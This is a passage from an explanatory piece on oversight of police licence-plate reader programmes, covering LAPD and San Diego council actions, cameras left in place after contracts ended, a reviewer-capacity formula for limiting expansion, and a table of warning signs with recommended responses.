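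The LAPD tightened its rules with a new policy that gives it full ownership of the data and requires senior officials to approve sharing with certain outside agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amid Flock backlash, LAPD moves forward with license plate readers* (2026). Councilmember Hugo Soto-Martínez was still asking for independent audits in late October.

San Diego's council has more power because it reviews the authorisation of the city's surveillance technologies every year. In November, it unanimously withdrew permission for the police to use Flock's plate readers, five months after a majority of its members had voted to continue the contract with the company, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). It renewed permission for dozens of other technologies.

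The yearly review allowed the council to act, but much of the impetus came from a journalist's report that police had used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim he was suspected of having a relationship with. Police confirmed using plate data in at least six internal investigations, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, but deny that this was misuse. An audit that checked only whether each search had a case number might well have passed the searches in all six investigations.

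A vote to end a camera programme may not turn the cameras off. San Diego's cameras will stay up until the city and Flock agree on their removal. After Evanston, Illinois, shut down its cameras and ended its contract, Flock put some of them back without permission. The company said they were inactive, but the last two stayed up until March 2026. In Dayton, workers covered the city's cameras with black bin bags after residents asked whether they were still recording. A council can ask for better proof that cameras are off, such as a log showing that the number of plate reads has fallen to zero.

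### Limits on expansion and warning signs

An oversight body can also set a limit before a programme gets into trouble, by allowing new sensors only when reviewers have time for the extra alerts. If it wants to keep utilisation at or below 90%, the limit is:

new sensors = (0.9 × reviewer minutes a day − current review minutes) / (daily alerts per sensor × minutes per alert)

Suppose the invented city had 1,000 cameras before it expanded, each raising about one alert a day. Its nine reviewers have 3,240 minutes a day, so the 90% limit is 2,916 minutes. The alerts already take 3,027 minutes, so the city may not add any cameras. With 12 reviewers, it would have 861 minutes to spare and could add about 284 cameras. It would have to repeat the calculation before lengthening the watchlist, because a longer list produces more alerts at every camera. If the same staff do the auditing, the hours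 they spend on it count as current work.

The cut-offs in this table are judgements, and an organisation whose mistakes could get someone killed should set stricter ones.

| Warning sign | Measure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have little time to spare | Utilisation stays above 90% for a month | Add no sensors or watchlist entries until it falls |
| Outcomes are missing | More than 5% of alerts have a default entry or none | Remove the default and trace 300 of these alerts |
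| The watchlist is out of date | More than 10% of traced alerts come from entries that should be gone | Switch off alerts from that list until its owner corrects it |
| Reviews are getting hasty | The median review time falls by a quarter without better tools | Plant test cases and give each reviewer fewer alerts |
| Software closes correct alerts | It closes more than 2% of planted correct alerts | Return that type of alert to human reviewers |
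| Searches lack a good reason | A case file does not support a sampled search | Suspend the account and check all of that user's searches |
| Audits have lapsed | More than a year has passed since the last published audit | Halt expansion until the next one is public |
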